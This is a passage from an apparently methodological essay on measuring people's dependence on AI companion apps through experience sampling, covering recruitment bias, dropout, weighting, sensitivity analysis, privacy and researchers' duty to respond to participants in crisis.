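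Such people can take part in experience sampling if they have support. *Clinical benefits and challenges of ecological momentary assessment in individuals who self-injure* reports that patients who were prompted six times a day for 28 days answered 75% of the prompts, though the rate fell from 81% on the first day to 69% on the last. Most described the experience as positive, but 56% found the questions tiring and 64% found them emotionally overwhelming at times. There is therefore a good case for including people in treatment, provided that the burden is light and a clinician is available. Researchers can also balance a sample on mental health condition instead of excluding people, as in the experiment that Suh and colleagues followed up.

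Minors are nearly absent from repeated-measures studies of AI companions, and the companion trials described here enrolled adults. The two meta-analyses include many youth samples, which shows that teenagers will answer prompts, so feasibility is not the main obstacle. Researchers usually need parental consent, and teenagers may not want their parents to know that they have a companion. Studies that require this consent will probably miss the most secretive users.

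Studies of adults can recruit existing users or newcomers. Deng and colleagues recruited people who had already used role-play companions, to avoid novelty effects. This makes use more natural, but any dependence may have begun before the study. Recruiting existing users also overrepresents people who stay. Suppose 100 people install an app every week, of whom 90 quit after a week and ten stay for a year. At any given time, the app has 90 short-term users and 520 long-term ones, so long-term users make up 85% of current users but only 10% of installers.

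Recruiting newcomers solves this problem, but few of them will become dependent during the study. At the hypothetical rate of 2% a year used earlier, researchers would have to follow about 1,500 people for a year to observe 30 onsets, even if nobody dropped out. Restricting the study to lonely newcomers would raise the rate, but the results might not apply to people who start using AI for homework or coding and drift into emotional use.

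### Reducing the losses

Researchers would do best to recruit at random from a company's list of new users in the week they install the app. They could then compare people who joined with people who declined, at least in age and pattern of use. *Predicting Participation Willingness in Ecological Momentary Assessment of General Population Health* recommends well-described pools of this kind and statistical weighting. If night-time users were 10% of the list but 4% of the sample, each night-time user in the sample would count 2.5 times. Weighting cannot correct the sample if the loneliest night-time users are the ones who decline. The company would have to agree to the study, and it could supply totals for people who declined instead of individual records.

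Sampling in short bursts reduces the burden on participants, but the four two-week bursts of the Czech smartphone study leave gaps of about 77 days. A lasting rise in dependence that began at a random time would go unmeasured for 33 days on average, and a rise that lasted only 30 days would overlap with a burst in less than half of cases. Asking one question a week between bursts would narrow the gaps and add little burden. Bursts may improve compliance more than retention, since Drexl and colleagues' model predicts that doubling a youth study from 14 days to 28 lowers retention only from 96% to 94%.

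A companion study can fit most of what it needs at each prompt into four or five questions, so shorter surveys are worth trying even though the evidence for them is mixed. Prompts triggered by events may also help. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, a study of 626 European adults, found that people answered surveys triggered by sitting or walking more often than surveys sent at random times. They answered less often at weekends and later in the day. A companion study that relied on event prompts would get more answers, but it would no longer sample the random moments when people might be missing the AI.

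Researchers can keep collecting usage logs after a participant stops answering prompts. They could ask at enrolment for separate permission to send prompts and to collect logs, so that a participant who tires of the questions can stop them without withdrawing completely. The remaining answers probably understate dependence if the logs of those who stopped answering show a steep rise in late-night sessions, and probably overstate it if their use was fading. Neither pattern is proof, because logs don't record need, and people who share logs are a selected group, as are those who donate chat transcripts.

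Researchers can examine the remaining uncertainty with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under different assumptions about the people who left. In the example above, researchers know that 20 of the 164 who stayed are dependent, but know nothing about the 36 who left.

| Assumed rate of dependence among the 36 | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The same as among those who stayed | 12% |
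| Twice as high | 14% |
| Four times as high | 19% |
| All of them | 28% |

The range is wide but still informative, though heavier dropout would make it almost useless. If 2% of the 981 people who finished the MIT and OpenAI trial had become dependent (an invented figure), the rate among all 2,539 who enrolled could be anywhere from 0.8% to 62%. Assumptions can narrow the range, but preventing dropout narrows it more reliably.

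### Privacy and the duty to respond

Combining prompts with logs gives researchers an intimate record of someone's life. Elavsky and colleagues spent the first year of the Czech project on ethics and law, with weekly meetings of specialists, before they collected any data. Their app lets participants pause data collection at any time. Pausing creates gaps at the moments people most want to hide, but many would refuse to install the app without that option.

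Studies of teenagers have to protect their privacy from both researchers and parents. For *Participation and Power*, Oguine, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) interviewed six members of an American team that used a 30-day diary app with adolescent twins. Some parents had worried about privacy, while staff thought that teenagers wrote more openly because the app felt like a diary. This openness gives researchers a responsibility, because a teenager may write about suicide in an entry that nobody planned to read that night.

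The twin study had staff on call to check answers for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts. The Chinese chatbot trial excluded 16 people at risk of suicide and referred them for professional help. The MIT and OpenAI trial listed sources of support at the end of every survey. A list of helplines may be enough for a study that asks only how much people enjoyed a chat, but a study that asks about despair every evening needs someone to read the answers promptly and should tell participants how soon that will happen. If 200 people answered daily and 1% of answers raised concern, staff would need to contact two people a day.

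Responding to a participant in crisis also affects the data. A participant who receives help may never become dependent, so researchers should record the date of the contact and analyse the results with and without her later answers. Others may deny suicidal thoughts because they don't want a phone call. Researchers have to accept both losses, because letting a crisis develop for the sake of complete data would be unethical.
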